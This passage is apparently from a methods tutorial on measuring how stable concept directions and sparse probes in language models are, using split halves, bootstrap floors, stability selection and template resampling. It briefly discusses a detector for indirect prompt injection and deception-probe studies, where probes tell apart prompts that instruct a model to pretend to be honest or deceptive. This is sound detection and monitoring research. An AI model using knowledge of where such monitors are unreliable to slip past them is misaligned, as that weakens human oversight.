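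The correction assumes that the squared error halves when the data double. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) apply it to hidden states in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, but caution that its assumptions may not hold there. A developer can test the halving assumption by also comparing directions estimated from disjoint quarters of the data, which should agree at 1/(1 + 4r). If the halves agree at 0.33, the quarters should agree at about 0.20.

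The "true direction" in these formulas is the direction the estimator would return with unlimited texts from the same source, so it reflects any bias in the labels.

### Published scores on a common scale

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained linear probes for six moral concepts, such as care and loyalty, and studied the angles between them. Each probe was trained on 2,048-dimensional hidden states from 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral. To test stability, Reblitz-Richardson drew 200 bootstrap resamples of the pairs, retrained the probe on each, and called a direction stable if the retrained directions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the full-data direction.

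For a mean-like estimator, a score of b on this test corresponds to a split-half agreement of 2b² − 1, so the threshold of 0.8 corresponds to only 0.28. In the first six layers of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the averages ranged from 0.74 to 0.80, and Reblitz-Richardson advised caution about the angles in those layers. An average of 0.74 corresponds to a split-half agreement of about 0.10.

Each probe in a second set, for dilemmas between two moral concepts, had only 16 training pairs. Reblitz-Richardson lowered the threshold to 0.7 to allow for the smaller sample and found 239 of 240 combinations of dilemma and layer stable. For a mean-like estimator, 0.7 is just below the noise floor, so nearly every direction would pass.

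The moral directions contain signal, since they ranked the moral text above its neutral counterpart in more than 90% of pairs from a different style of writing. But this does not show that their exact angles, which the study set out to compare, are reliable.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, compared classifier weights from 200 bootstrap resamples with each other. Their classifier detects malicious instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads. It weights measurements from the model's attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) using a Fisher discriminant that ignores correlations between heads. Agreement between the weights was 0.96 to 0.99 on three datasets, 0.80 on the small AgentDojo dataset and 0.77 on InjecAgent, which has very few harmless examples.

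They treat these scores as the highest similarity two datasets could reach with finite data. For a mean-like estimator, this bound is too high because resamples of the same dataset share data, unlike resamples of different datasets. If a second dataset had the same true direction and noise as AgentDojo, resamples of the two would have a similarity of about 0.60, not 0.80. The conclusion that AgentDojo has different weights still holds, since its similarity to the other datasets was at most 0.17.

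Said and colleagues used split halves. They wrote or collected 100 pairs of a pleased and an annoyed message in each of three languages, with four pairs on each of 25 topics. They used ten topics to choose a layer, then randomly split the other fifteen into groups of seven and eight 100 times and measured how closely the directions from the two groups agreed. For mean-difference directions from the last token, agreement was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba, depending on the model.

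The next table puts some of these scores on a common scale, treating every estimator as if it were a mean difference.

| Case | Reported score | Split-half agreement | Independent-sample agreement | Cosine with true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral concepts, "stable" threshold | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Moral concepts, lowest early-layer average | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Attention weights, AgentDojo | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
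| Sentiment in Yoruba, Gemma 4 E2B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Sentiment in English, Gemma 4 E4B | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The two reported scores of 0.80 reflect quite different levels of precision. The Yoruba direction has a split-half score of 0.10, but it would score about 0.74 in a bootstrap against the full data and about 0.83 if each run dropped 20% of the texts.

### Finding the floor for a trained probe

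The formulas are only a guide for trained probes, because a probe does not just average its examples. In an idealised case where the training vectors are equally long and all perpendicular, a probe that maximises the margin between the classes gives every distinct example the same weight, so duplicates add nothing. A bootstrap resample contains about 63% of the distinct examples, so in this case its direction has a cosine of about 0.80 (√0.63) with the full-data direction, even if the labels are random.

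This is higher than the 0.71 for a mean difference and equals the threshold in the moral-concepts study. That study's probes were not trained to this ideal solution, and real hidden states are not perpendicular, so the probes' actual floor could be higher or lower.

The random starting weights also affect the cosine between refits. Plain gradient descent on the logistic loss only moves w along combinations of the training vectors. With 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions, most of the starting vector lies outside their span and remains in the finished probe. This leftover part raises the cosine if every refit starts from the same random weights, because the refits share it, and lowers the cosine if they start from different ones. Other optimisers can also leave traces of the starting weights, particularly when training is short.

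Reblitz-Richardson saw a similar effect when measuring how similar the six moral directions were to one another during the model's training. In a run without a fixed seed, the average cosine jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38, with spikes at every 5,000th training step. The pattern disappeared when every probe used the same seed. A fixed seed makes the calculation repeatable, but it does not show how much the probes' starting weights contribute to the score. Starting from zero, or solving a penalised regression to convergence, avoids the problem.

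The most dependable way to find the floor is to rerun the whole pipeline on shuffled labels:

1. Shuffle the labels once across the dataset. For paired prompts, swap the two labels in a random half of the pairs.
2. Apply the same resampling procedure to the relabelled data, with the same tuning, layer choice and seed policy as in the real analysis.
3. Record the average score.
4. Repeat with new shuffles.

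The shuffle has to come before the resampling. If each bootstrap resample got its own random labels, two resamples would not share noise, and the floor would look lower than it is. A later section explains how to turn the shuffled scores into p-values.

Agreement between split halves has a floor near zero for most estimators, including probes, and can reveal large differences that overlapping samples hide. Said and colleagues compared the mean difference with logistic probe weights on the same split halves. The mean difference agreed better in all 23 usable combinations of model, language and token choice. In English, agreement between halves in Gemma 4 E2B was 0.86 for the mean difference and 0.52 for the probe. In Yoruba, the probe weights from the two halves agreed at −0.02, although a probe at that layer classified 62.5% of messages correctly. The comparison somewhat favours the mean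 difference, because they chose each layer for that estimator's stability and did not tune the probe's penalty.

### How much the score varies by chance

A floor of zero is an average, and a single comparison can land well above it. The amount of variation depends on how many dimensions the noise really occupies. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the noise and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, the effective dimension is

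d_eff = (Tr Σ)²/Tr(Σ²)

If the noise has equal variance along k axes and none elsewhere, d_eff is k. The dot product of two independent noise vectors has a standard deviation proportional to √Tr(Σ²), and the product of their lengths is proportional to Tr Σ. The cosine between the two vectors therefore has a standard deviation of about 1/√d_eff.

In a hidden state with 4,096 entries of equal variance, the standard deviation of the cosine expected by chance is 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 would be strong evidence of a shared signal. Now suppose one axis carries a tenth of the variance, perhaps because the texts differ in length, and the rest is spread evenly. The effective dimension drops to about 98 and the standard deviation rises to 0.10, so a cosine of 0.1 would be unremarkable. The number of entries in the hidden state is therefore a poor guide to how surprising a cosine is.

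The formula can underestimate d_eff on a small dataset, because the sample covariance of n vectors has variance in at most n − 1 dimensions and the formula can't return more than that. The standard deviation of single split-half scores under shuffled labels gives 1/√d_eff directly, without this limit.

Averaging over repeated splits reduces the variation due to the choice of split, but not the variation due to the sample. When there is no signal, each source contributes half of the variance of a single split-half score. With an effective dimension of 98, averaging over 100 splits reduces the standard deviation due to the choice of split to about 0.007, but the standard deviation due to the sample stays at about 0.07 however many splits the developer runs. An error bar computed from the spread across splits would not include the variation due to the sample.

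Said and colleagues estimated this second part with a jackknife over topics. They removed one of the fifteen topics at a time from the existing splits, recomputed the average score, and used the variation among the fifteen results to form a 95% interval. For Yoruba in Gemma 4 E2B, the score of 0.10 had an interval from −0.10 to 0.30. In simulated data, their intervals for several agreement measures contained the true value between 93.3% and 99.7% of the time.

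These intervals do not include the effect of choosing a different layer. Said and colleagues also tried other ways of splitting the 25 topics into selection and evaluation sets, which could also change the chosen layer. Across these splits, the same Yoruba score ranged from −0.12 to 0.28.

### When dimensions rival or exceed examples

For the mean difference, the bootstrap estimates the variance correctly on average in any number of dimensions, apart from a factor of (n − 1)/n. Its high floor affects only how to interpret the results, and the formulas above can correct for it. For regression and trained probes, however, the variance estimate itself can be wrong.

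El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, studied linear regression with n examples and p dimensions, where p is smaller than n but not negligible. Their goal was only a correct confidence interval for a single coefficient. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples whole examples, overestimated the variance in least-squares regression by a factor of about 1.3 when p/n was 0.3. Their theory predicts a factor of 3 when p/n is 0.5.

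A bootstrap resample of n examples contains only about 63% of the distinct examples in the original data. Fitting p coefficients to fewer distinct examples makes the coefficients vary more. Once p/n exceeds about 0.63, a large resample almost certainly has fewer distinct examples than dimensions, so least squares has no unique solution.

A common alternative, the residual bootstrap, keeps the inputs fixed and resamples the errors of the fitted model. It erred in the opposite direction, producing intervals that were too narrow, because the fitted model's errors are smaller than the true ones. In simulations, its 95% intervals missed the true coefficient 10% to 15% of the time at a p/n of 0.3, and about 20% of the time at 0.5. The jackknife overestimated the variance by a factor of 1/(1 − p/n), which is 2 when p/n is 0.5. El Karoui and Purdom found corrections for some of these errors, but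 the corrections depend on assumptions about how the data were generated.

Adding a penalty makes the fit unique, but resampling can still misestimate its bias and variance. Clarté and colleagues extended the analysis to ridge regression and penalised logistic regression, in an idealised model with independent Gaussian inputs. They found that the bootstrap, subsampling and the jackknife estimate bias and variance reliably only when examples far outnumber dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimates do not converge to the right values even at the best penalty. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that a method can estimate well without giving valid uncertainties, so good accuracy does not show that the uncertainty estimates are reliable.

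Most probes fall into this difficult range. The moral-concept probes had 64 examples for 2,048 dimensions, about 0.03 examples per dimension. For such a probe, the bootstrap produces the wrong amount of variation, and the overlap between resamples raises the cosine. These two errors may not cancel.

Split halves do not depend on this theory. Two probes trained on disjoint halves are independent, so their average cosine is a fair estimate of the agreement at half the sample size, whatever the number of dimensions. Only extrapolating to the full sample requires an assumption. When the quarter-sample check fails, a developer should report the uncorrected score and the size of the halves.

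### How quickly more data help

For the mean difference, r falls in proportion to 1/n. Wenkmann and Garreau extend this rule to other estimators with a 1/N result for concept activation vectors, where N is the number of random reference examples. They measure variability as the sum of the variances of a vector's entries. They prove that the error of a penalised logistic vector, multiplied by √N, approaches a normal distribution as N grows, and they prove similar results for the mean difference and support vector machines. Experiments on images, text, tables and multimodal data agreed with the theory.

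The 1/N rule leaves out the error from the concept examples. The mean difference has total squared error T₁/n₁ + T₀/N, where n₁ and N are the numbers of concept and reference examples, and T₁ and T₀ are the total variances of the two classes. A developer with 50 concept examples can shrink the second term by adding reference examples, but the first stays at T₁/50. Resampling only the reference examples would miss this error, so the procedure needs to resample both classes.

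A developer can also use the 1/n rule to estimate how much more data is needed. If the split-half score is c, the noise ratio is r = (1 − c)/(2c), so a score of 0.33 gives r = 1. For directions from independent samples to agree at 0.9, r must be 1/9, so reaching that level from r = 1 takes nine times as many texts. For the Yoruba direction in Gemma 4 E2B, r is about 4.5, and the same target would take roughly 40 times as much data, or 2,400 pairs instead of 60. These estimates assume that the new texts come from the same source and add new topics in proportion to their number.

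Quantities computed from the direction may settle more slowly than the direction itself. One example is the score from the first section for whether a concept pushes a classifier toward a class. This TCAV score is the share of inputs for which a small push along the vector would raise the classifier's score for that class. Each input counts as a yes or a no. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, model the measured effect of the push on one input as a normal variable with mean μ and variance σ²/N. The probability of a yes is then

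Φ(√N μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the concept has no effect on that input, μ is zero and the probability is one half for any N. The vector becomes steadily more precise, but the vote remains a coin toss. With a weak effect the vote does settle eventually, but only after N has grown well beyond (σ/μ)².

The usual remedy is to divide the examples into several batches, compute a vector and a score from each, and average the scores. Schnoor and colleagues argue against this because each batch gives a noisier vector, which pulls the average score toward one half. They recommend computing one vector from all the examples and replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, so that an effect near zero counts as about one half. In their model, a suitable smooth function gives the same expected score as the batch method with no larger variance.

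A text that scores close to a monitoring threshold can fall above it with one direction and below it with another, even when the two directions have a high cosine similarity. A developer should therefore compute both the direction and the final quantity of interest, such as the set of flagged texts, from each half of the data.

### Which procedure to use

Split halves are the best default for both mean differences and probes:

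1. Set aside some groups of texts for choosing the layer and the penalty range, and use the remaining groups to measure agreement.
2. Divide the remaining groups into disjoint halves, and rerun every step that depends on the data in each half.
3. Average the signed cosine over 100 random divisions. If training is slow, 20 divisions will usually do, as in the probe comparison by Said and colleagues.
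4. Repeat the procedure on at least 20 sets of shuffled labels to find the floor and its spread.
5. Leave out one group at a time to obtain an interval for the average.

Choosing the layer on separate texts prevents a chance maximum from inflating the score, but it does not ensure that the layer represents the concept. In one Yoruba analysis that averaged over all tokens, the layer with the highest agreement in the selection topics scored 0.94, but its sentiment direction had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length. Said and colleagues therefore excluded any layer where this absolute cosine was 0.15 or more, which left no layers in this analysis.

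The report on a direction should give the uncorrected split-half score with its interval, the number of texts and groups in each half, and the shuffled-label floor. It should also name the estimator, its penalty and scaling, the layer, and how the random seed was handled. The Spearman–Brown value and its square root are also useful when the quarter-sample check supports them. A negative average score should be reported as negative and left uncorrected. Maier and colleagues show that replacing negative estimates with zero biases the result upward when the signal is weak, because estimates that are low by chance are raised to zero while those that are high by chance are kept.

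A reader who has only a bootstrap or subsampling score can use it to estimate the split-half agreement of a mean difference. The estimate is 2b² − 1 if b is the score between a bootstrap and the full data, and 2b − 1 if b is the score between two bootstraps. For subsamples, the reader can set the score equal to (1 + r)/(1 + r/f), solve for r, and substitute the result in 1/(1 + 2r). For a trained probe, any claim about stability requires comparing the score with a floor obtained by running the same procedure on shuffled labels.

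## Using stability selection when the probe picks out features

Split-half tests compare whole vectors, which suits a probe that gives weight to every entry of the hidden state. Other probes set most weights to exactly zero and keep a short list of features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder. A developer who wants to explain such a probe, or build a steering vector from its features, needs to know which features would be selected again with different texts. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, proposed estimating this by rerunning the selection on many random halves of the data and counting how often each feature appears. They also derived an upper bound on the expected number of false selections.

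### The procedure

Stability selection needs a selector, a procedure that takes labelled data and returns a list of features. For probes, the usual choice is logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds λ(|w₁| + … + |w_p|) to the loss. Unlike a ridge penalty, an L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and the selector returns the features whose weights are nonzero. Lowering λ selects more features. The same penalty in linear regression is called the lasso.

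1. Draw half of the texts at random, taking each text at most once.
2. Run the selector on this half, lowering the penalty until q features have entered.
3. Record which features entered.
4. Repeat about 100 times with new random halves.
5. For each feature, compute the share of runs that selected it.
6. Keep the features whose share is at least a threshold π.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest a threshold between 0.6 and 0.9, and report that results tend to be very similar within this range.

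Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried stability selection on 115 bacterial samples, using measurements of 4,088 genes to predict vitamin B2 production. They shuffled all but six of the genes across the samples, so only those six could carry real information. With the ordinary lasso, three of the six stood out, and the penalty chosen by cross-validation led to 14 shuffled genes being selected. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled. All six ranked ahead of the shuffled genes when they also varied each gene's penalty at random from run to run, a variant they call the randomised lasso.

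### The bound on false selections

Let p be the number of candidate features, q the average number that the selector picks from a half, and V the number of noise features on the final list. For any threshold π above one half, the bound is

E(V) ≤ q²/((2π − 1)p)

For an autoencoder with 16,384 features, a selector that picks 50 per run and a threshold of 0.9, this gives 2,500/(0.8 × 16,384), or about 0.19. If the whole analysis were repeated many times on new data, the final lists would contain, on average, at most about one noise feature per five analyses.

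The reason for the formula is easiest to see in a version from Shah and Samworth's *Variable selection with error control* (2011), which pairs each random half of the data with the half it leaves out. Suppose the selector picks a certain noise feature on a random half with probability θ. If it picks the feature on only one half of a pair, that pair contributes one pick out of two. The feature can therefore be picked on 90% of the halves only if the selector picks it on both halves in at least 80% of the pairs. For a general threshold π, that minimum share of pairs is 2π − 1.

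The two halves have no text in common, so both pick the feature with probability θ². By Markov's inequality, the chance that this happens in at least a fraction 2π − 1 of the pairs is at most θ²/(2π − 1). If θ is q/p, or about 0.003, this bound is about 0.000012 per feature, which adds up to 0.19 over 16,384 features.

The proof requires two disjoint subsamples of equal size. Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2014), in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, therefore warn against tuning the subsample size, since larger subsamples would need a different bound. They recommend fixing the tolerable number of false selections and the threshold, then solving for q. To allow one false selection at a threshold of 0.9, q can be as high as 114 in the autoencoder example. q should also be large enough for the list to hold every feature that matters, because a feature that never fits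 on the list can't become stable.

### What the bound assumes

Meinshausen and Bühlmann assume that the selector does no worse than random guessing, which is easy to accept. They also assume that the noise features are exchangeable, which in practice means that the selector is equally likely to pick any of them.

Autoencoder features are unlikely to meet this second condition. A feature that is active in one text out of a thousand will usually be zero throughout a small sample, so the selector can't pick it, but it may often pick a feature that follows sentence length. Suppose that 100 noise features each had a 50% chance of selection and the rest had no chance. The average q would still be 50, but the upper bound from the argument above would be 31 false selections instead of 0.19.

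Shah and Samworth drop both assumptions, but they instead bound the average number of features on the final list that the selector picks from a random half of the data with probability at most θ, usually set to q/p. With 1,000 features, 50 picks per run and a threshold of 0.6, the final list contains on average at most a quarter as many of these features as a single run selects. The bound holds for any number of complementary pairs, and they recommend 50.

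They also tighten the bound by assuming that, for each of these rarely picked features, the share of pairs in which both halves pick the feature has a single-peaked distribution. The table shows both bounds for the autoencoder example with 50 pairs.

| Threshold π | Bound with no assumption about shape | Bound with a single peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

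Under the single-peak assumption, a developer could lower the threshold to 0.75 and still have a smaller bound than the general one at 0.9.

None of these bounds covers a spurious feature that the selector picks often. Hofner and colleagues argue that a variable with an above-average chance of selection is hard to think of as noise. That is reasonable for prediction, but it doesn't help a developer whose labels don't separate truthfulness from obedience. The selector would pick an obedience feature in nearly every run, so stability selection would keep it.

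### Which probes the method suits

Stability selection suits sparse probes over autoencoder features or individual neurons. It also suits choosing attention heads or layers, although the bound is weaker when there are few candidates. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks the 32 heads of one layer-selection method in LLaMA-7B by how much they improve factual accuracy, using five random sets of 100 questions. Head 6 was among the top three in four of the five sets and came first in three. Picking three heads out of 32 with a threshold of 0.9 gives a bound of 0.35, even with proper half-samples. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so a developer may get a clearer answer by counting how often each range of layers is selected, rather than each layer.

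Stability selection does not suit a dense direction, such as a mean difference or a ridge probe. These estimators give every entry a non-zero weight, so q equals p and the bound on false selections exceeds the total number of entries. A cutoff on the weights would produce an arbitrary list. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), a general machine-learning tool, marks a feature as selected when its importance is above the median for that run, and keeps features that pass in at least 70% of runs. If all the importances differ, q is about p/2, and the bound would be about 62.5% of all features.

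The entries of a hidden state also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. In models such as Llama, a developer could rotate all the hidden states and adjust the weight matrices to match without changing the outputs. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the direction (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), so one important entry becomes two. Rotation doesn't change the cosine similarity between two directions, which is why the previous section used it for dense directions. Neurons inside a feed-forward block do have fixed axes, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately.

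### Judging a "fortune cookies" feature

One developer trained an elastic-net probe, which combines the L1 and ridge penalties, to separate statements about AI and computers from statements about people and older ways of doing things. The data consisted of 64 pairs, one of which contrasted language models that generate text with authors who write novels by hand. Before training, the developer narrowed about 16,000 autoencoder features from layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to the 2,000 with the highest F-scores, which compare the variation between the classes with the variation within them.

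Cross-validation resulted in a pure L1 penalty, and 82 features received non-zero weights. The probe classified 88.5% of its validation texts correctly. The largest weight in magnitude, 0.047, went to a feature labelled as references to innovation and technology. The eighth largest, −0.016, went to one labelled as fortune cookies and superstitions. The developer wasn't sure whether that feature was wrong or fortune cookies really mattered. This also affected steering, because the developer's steering vector was a sum of the features' output directions, weighted by their probe weights.

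The size of the weight doesn't show whether the feature would reappear with other texts. To find out, the developer could split the 64 pairs into two halves of 32, keeping each pair together, and do the following in each half:

1. Compute the F-scores from that half only and keep the top 2,000 features.
2. Lower the L1 penalty until 50 features have entered.
3. Record whether the fortune-cookie feature is one of them.

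Fifty such splits give 100 runs. At a threshold of 0.9, the feature would pass if it appeared in 95 of them, however small its weight, and fail if it appeared in 30. The value of p is still the full number of features, about 16,000, because each run fills its 2,000 places from all of them.

Passing would show only that the feature reliably separates these two sets of statements. The statements without AI might share some wording that activates it, or its label might be wrong. The developer would need to read the texts that activate the feature and test it on new contrasts. A feature that fails may still be relevant, since 32 pairs are few and a weak but real feature could easily miss the threshold.

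The F-score filter belongs inside each run because it uses the labels. If the developer filtered once on all 128 texts, the texts left out of a half would still influence which features could enter, and the two halves would no longer be independent. For example, if the filter kept only 50 features and the selector then picked 50, all 50 would have a share of 100%, even with random labels. Keeping 2,000 features makes the effect smaller, but the proof still doesn't apply.

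A filter that ignores the labels avoids this problem. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) keeps the 512 features with the highest average activation out of 32,768, but acknowledges that this may discard rare but important ones.

### When correlated features split the vote

Suppose five autoencoder features respond to the same concept and are nearly interchangeable. Once an L1 probe includes one of them, the others add little, so each run tends to pick just one, and small random differences between samples determine which. Each feature then appears in about 20% of runs, so all five miss the threshold even though every run found the concept.

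Faletto and Bien (2022) prove a simple case of this in *Cluster Stability Selection*. When two features are equally good, low-noise stand-ins for a strong hidden signal, the lasso tends to select one of them, each with equal probability, and then a weaker signal before the other stand-in. They also simulated 200 observations with ten stand-ins for one strong signal, ten weaker signals and 80 noise features. Many of the weaker signals had higher selection shares than the stand-ins, although any stand-in would have been a better predictor. For most list sizes, stability selection predicted new data worse than the plain lasso did.

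Faletto and Bien address this by counting how often a run picks at least one member of a group, so the five interchangeable features would together score close to 100%. They prove that the error guarantees still hold. The developer should form the groups from correlations between activations, without using the labels, and count groups instead of features in p and q. When group sizes are very unequal, large groups can score higher by chance. If each noise feature has a 0.3% chance of selection, a group of 100 could appear in up to 30% of runs. For downstream use, Faletto and Bien replace each important group with a weighted average of its members, and one of their schemes gives more weight to the members that runs picked more often.

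Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014), in *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, instead divide the features at random into several sets in each run and apply the selector to each set separately, so a feature often doesn't compete with its near-duplicates. With ten sets of equal size, two interchangeable features land in different sets about 90% of the time. In their experiments, this approach generally did better unless the sets were too small. An elastic net also helps because its ridge penalty spreads weight over correlated features, so they can be selected together, but they then take up more of the q places.

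Correlated features are common among neurons in language models. *H-Neurons* (2025) used an L1 probe to find neurons associated with hallucination, meaning false or unsupported answers. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach with three sets of questions on Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 neurons. Their probes selected four to ten neurons per set in the runs they checked. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the probe had not selected.

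They also refitted each probe on five bootstrap resamples and compared the lists of selected neurons using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear on either list. The average similarity ranged from 0.45 to 0.69. For two lists of four neurons, 0.45 means about 2.5 in common. When they refitted the probes with a ridge penalty and took the same number of top-ranked neurons, these included at most a quarter of the neurons the L1 probes had selected. The L1 probes still detected hallucinations, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.97. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons are predictive but that the probe does not identify a unique location for hallucination.

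### Uses on language models so far

Few published studies apply stability selection to the internal features of language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) observes that researchers who search for circuits (the parts of a network that produce a behaviour) seldom report any stability analysis.

The most direct application is *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026), which combines an elastic net with stability selection to find neurons associated with errors in the citations that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct writes. It treats authors, titles and other fields separately. Amplifying the selected neurons increased the errors and suppressing them improved accuracy, while suppressing random neurons did not improve it. With about 1.77 million candidate neurons and a threshold of 0.9, the formula would allow nearly 1,190 selections per run with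 one expected false selection. But the paper divides each neuron's contribution by the size of its layer's total output, which can make contributions within a layer rise and fall together, so the formula's assumption of equal selection probabilities is doubtful.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) applies a similar frequency rule without half-samples. To find neurons that help separate human from AI-written text, it keeps those that a sparse probe selected in at least 12 of 15 fits. Depending on which model had written the AI text, 45 to 62 of 9,216 neurons met this threshold, and a probe restricted to them reached 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy. The sets of neurons selected in different fits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.67 to 0.76, compared with 0.003 to 0.005 for random sets. That comparison probably exaggerates the stability, because cross-validation folds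 usually share most of their training texts. Fits on shuffled labels would give a fairer baseline.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) borrows the counting step but varies the analysis settings instead of the data. For each prompt, the method prunes a map of connections between features at several thresholds and keeps the connections that survive all of them. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the resulting circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned versions. If the settings are nested, the result is just the most heavily pruned version. Parekh notes that the scores carry no formal error guarantee, and they do not measure how the circuit would change with other prompts.

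Enkhbayar uses knockoffs, a different method with its own error control. Each feature gets a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the labels beyond what the real features contain. The method selects a feature if its weight exceeds its copy's by a large enough margin. On 4,096 film-review sentences in Pythia-70M, a very small model, it selected 129 of the 512 features with a target of at most 10% false discoveries, or about 13 of the 129. The guarantee depends on modelling the activations correctly. Enkhbayar modelled them as Gaussian, which is a poor match for autoencoder features that are often exactly zero.

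All of these methods take the list of candidate features as given, but retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce a different list. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that features that reappear across such runs tend to be easier to interpret, while less stable ones can still help reconstruct the hidden states. Resampling texts with one fixed autoencoder cannot detect this variation. Doing so requires a second autoencoder and a way to match features between the two, usually by cosine similarity.

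Training several autoencoders takes a lot of compute, but *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim and Dasari, 2026) shows that statistics from a single training run can predict which features will reappear after retraining. The best single predictor was the number of close neighbours a feature has, and features with more neighbours were more likely to reappear. If close neighbours also tend to be active on the same texts, the features most likely to reappear may also be the most likely to split selections with their neighbours, which is another reason to count selections by group.

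## Choosing what to resample: examples, prompts or datasets

Resampling can only reveal variation that the procedure reproduces. If every text uses the same prompt template (the fixed wording around each text), resampling can't show how much the direction depends on that wording, just as it can't show the effect of an autoencoder's training when the autoencoder is fixed. For example, if every text begins with the same instruction, that instruction appears throughout every split half and bootstrap resample, and its effect on the direction counts as agreement.

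### High agreement across examples, low agreement across templates

Suppose that a developer writes four templates and fills each with 100 pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without. Under every template, the concept adds 1 to the first entry of the hidden state. Each template also makes the concept add 2 to another entry, which differs from template to template. Without sampling noise, the mean differences would be:

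| Template | Mean difference |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 2, 0, 0, 0) |
| B | (1, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| C | (1, 0, 0, 2, 0) |
| D | (1, 0, 0, 0, 2) |

The average direction over all four templates is (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the shared direction (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). If the developer splits the pairs at random within each template, both halves give this same average, so their cosine similarity is 1. If one half instead contains templates A and B and the other contains C and D, the directions are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), and their cosine similarity is only 0.33.

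With sampling noise, the expected squared error of the mean difference is

U/k + T/n

where k is the number of templates, n the total number of pairs, U the variance between templates (4 in this example) and T the variance between pairs within a template. More pairs shrink the second term, but only more templates shrink the first. If s is the shared mean difference, halves made of different templates agree at about

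1/(1 + 2(U/k + T/n)/|s|²)

The next table shows both kinds of agreement when T is 40.

| Data | Halves share templates | Halves have different templates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 templates, 100 pairs each | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| 4 templates, 1,000 pairs each | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 40 templates, 10 pairs each | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Spreading the original 400 pairs over 40 templates more than doubles the agreement between templates, whereas collecting ten times as many pairs under the same templates barely helps.

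### Resampling whole templates, topics or sources

The cluster bootstrap follows the same steps as the ordinary bootstrap, except that the developer resamples whole templates, topics or sources instead of single texts. The developer draws k groups with replacement from the k available and keeps all the texts in each group drawn.

Bootstrapping groups has the same high floor on the cosine as the ordinary bootstrap, and it also needs a reasonable number of groups. Four templates allow only 35 distinct resamples, and their spread underestimates the variance between templates by about a quarter. With a single template, every resample is the original dataset, so the cosine is exactly 1 however unreliable the direction is. A developer with four templates can instead try all three ways of splitting them into two pairs.

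Another option is leave-one-source-out refitting, which estimates the direction from all sources but one and compares it with the direction from the omitted source alone. In the example, the direction from templates B, C and D agrees with the direction from A at 0.29. Comparing the B, C and D direction with the direction from all four templates would give 0.93, because both use B, C and D.

The developer should also check how well the refitted direction classifies examples from the omitted source. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) similarly built its directions from 16 pairs of prompts and scored them on four datasets that supplied none of those pairs. This tests whether the direction works on new sources, but not whether another 16 pairs would produce the same direction.

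The right unit to resample depends on the claim. If a monitor will always use one template, variation between templates doesn't matter. But a claim to have found "the deception direction" covers wordings the developer has not tried, so the developer needs to resample wordings.

### How much the prompt matters

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much several choices affect deception probes. Each probe learns to distinguish two system prompts (standing instructions to the model), which tell the model to pretend to be either honest or deceptive. The model's reply is the same factual statement in both cases. The probe doesn't see the last five tokens of the reply, which makes it harder for the probe to rely on whether the statement is true.

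One study trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens used. It estimated how much each choice contributed to the variance in the probes' AUROC, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
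| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Resampling the facts under one instruction pair would miss the effect of changing the instructions, which mattered most. But the percentages depend on the options compared. Natarajan and colleagues tried only three layers in Gemma, and a narrower range of instructions would probably have accounted for less of the variance. They also measured variance in performance, not in the angle between directions.

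Different instruction pairs may also pick out different kinds of deception. On one part of MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the default pair gave an AUROC of 0.374. A pair about lying under pressure gave 0.697, although Natarajan and colleagues selected that pair after seeing the results. The directions from two instruction pairs can therefore differ because the pairs define different concepts, in which case averaging the directions may not help.

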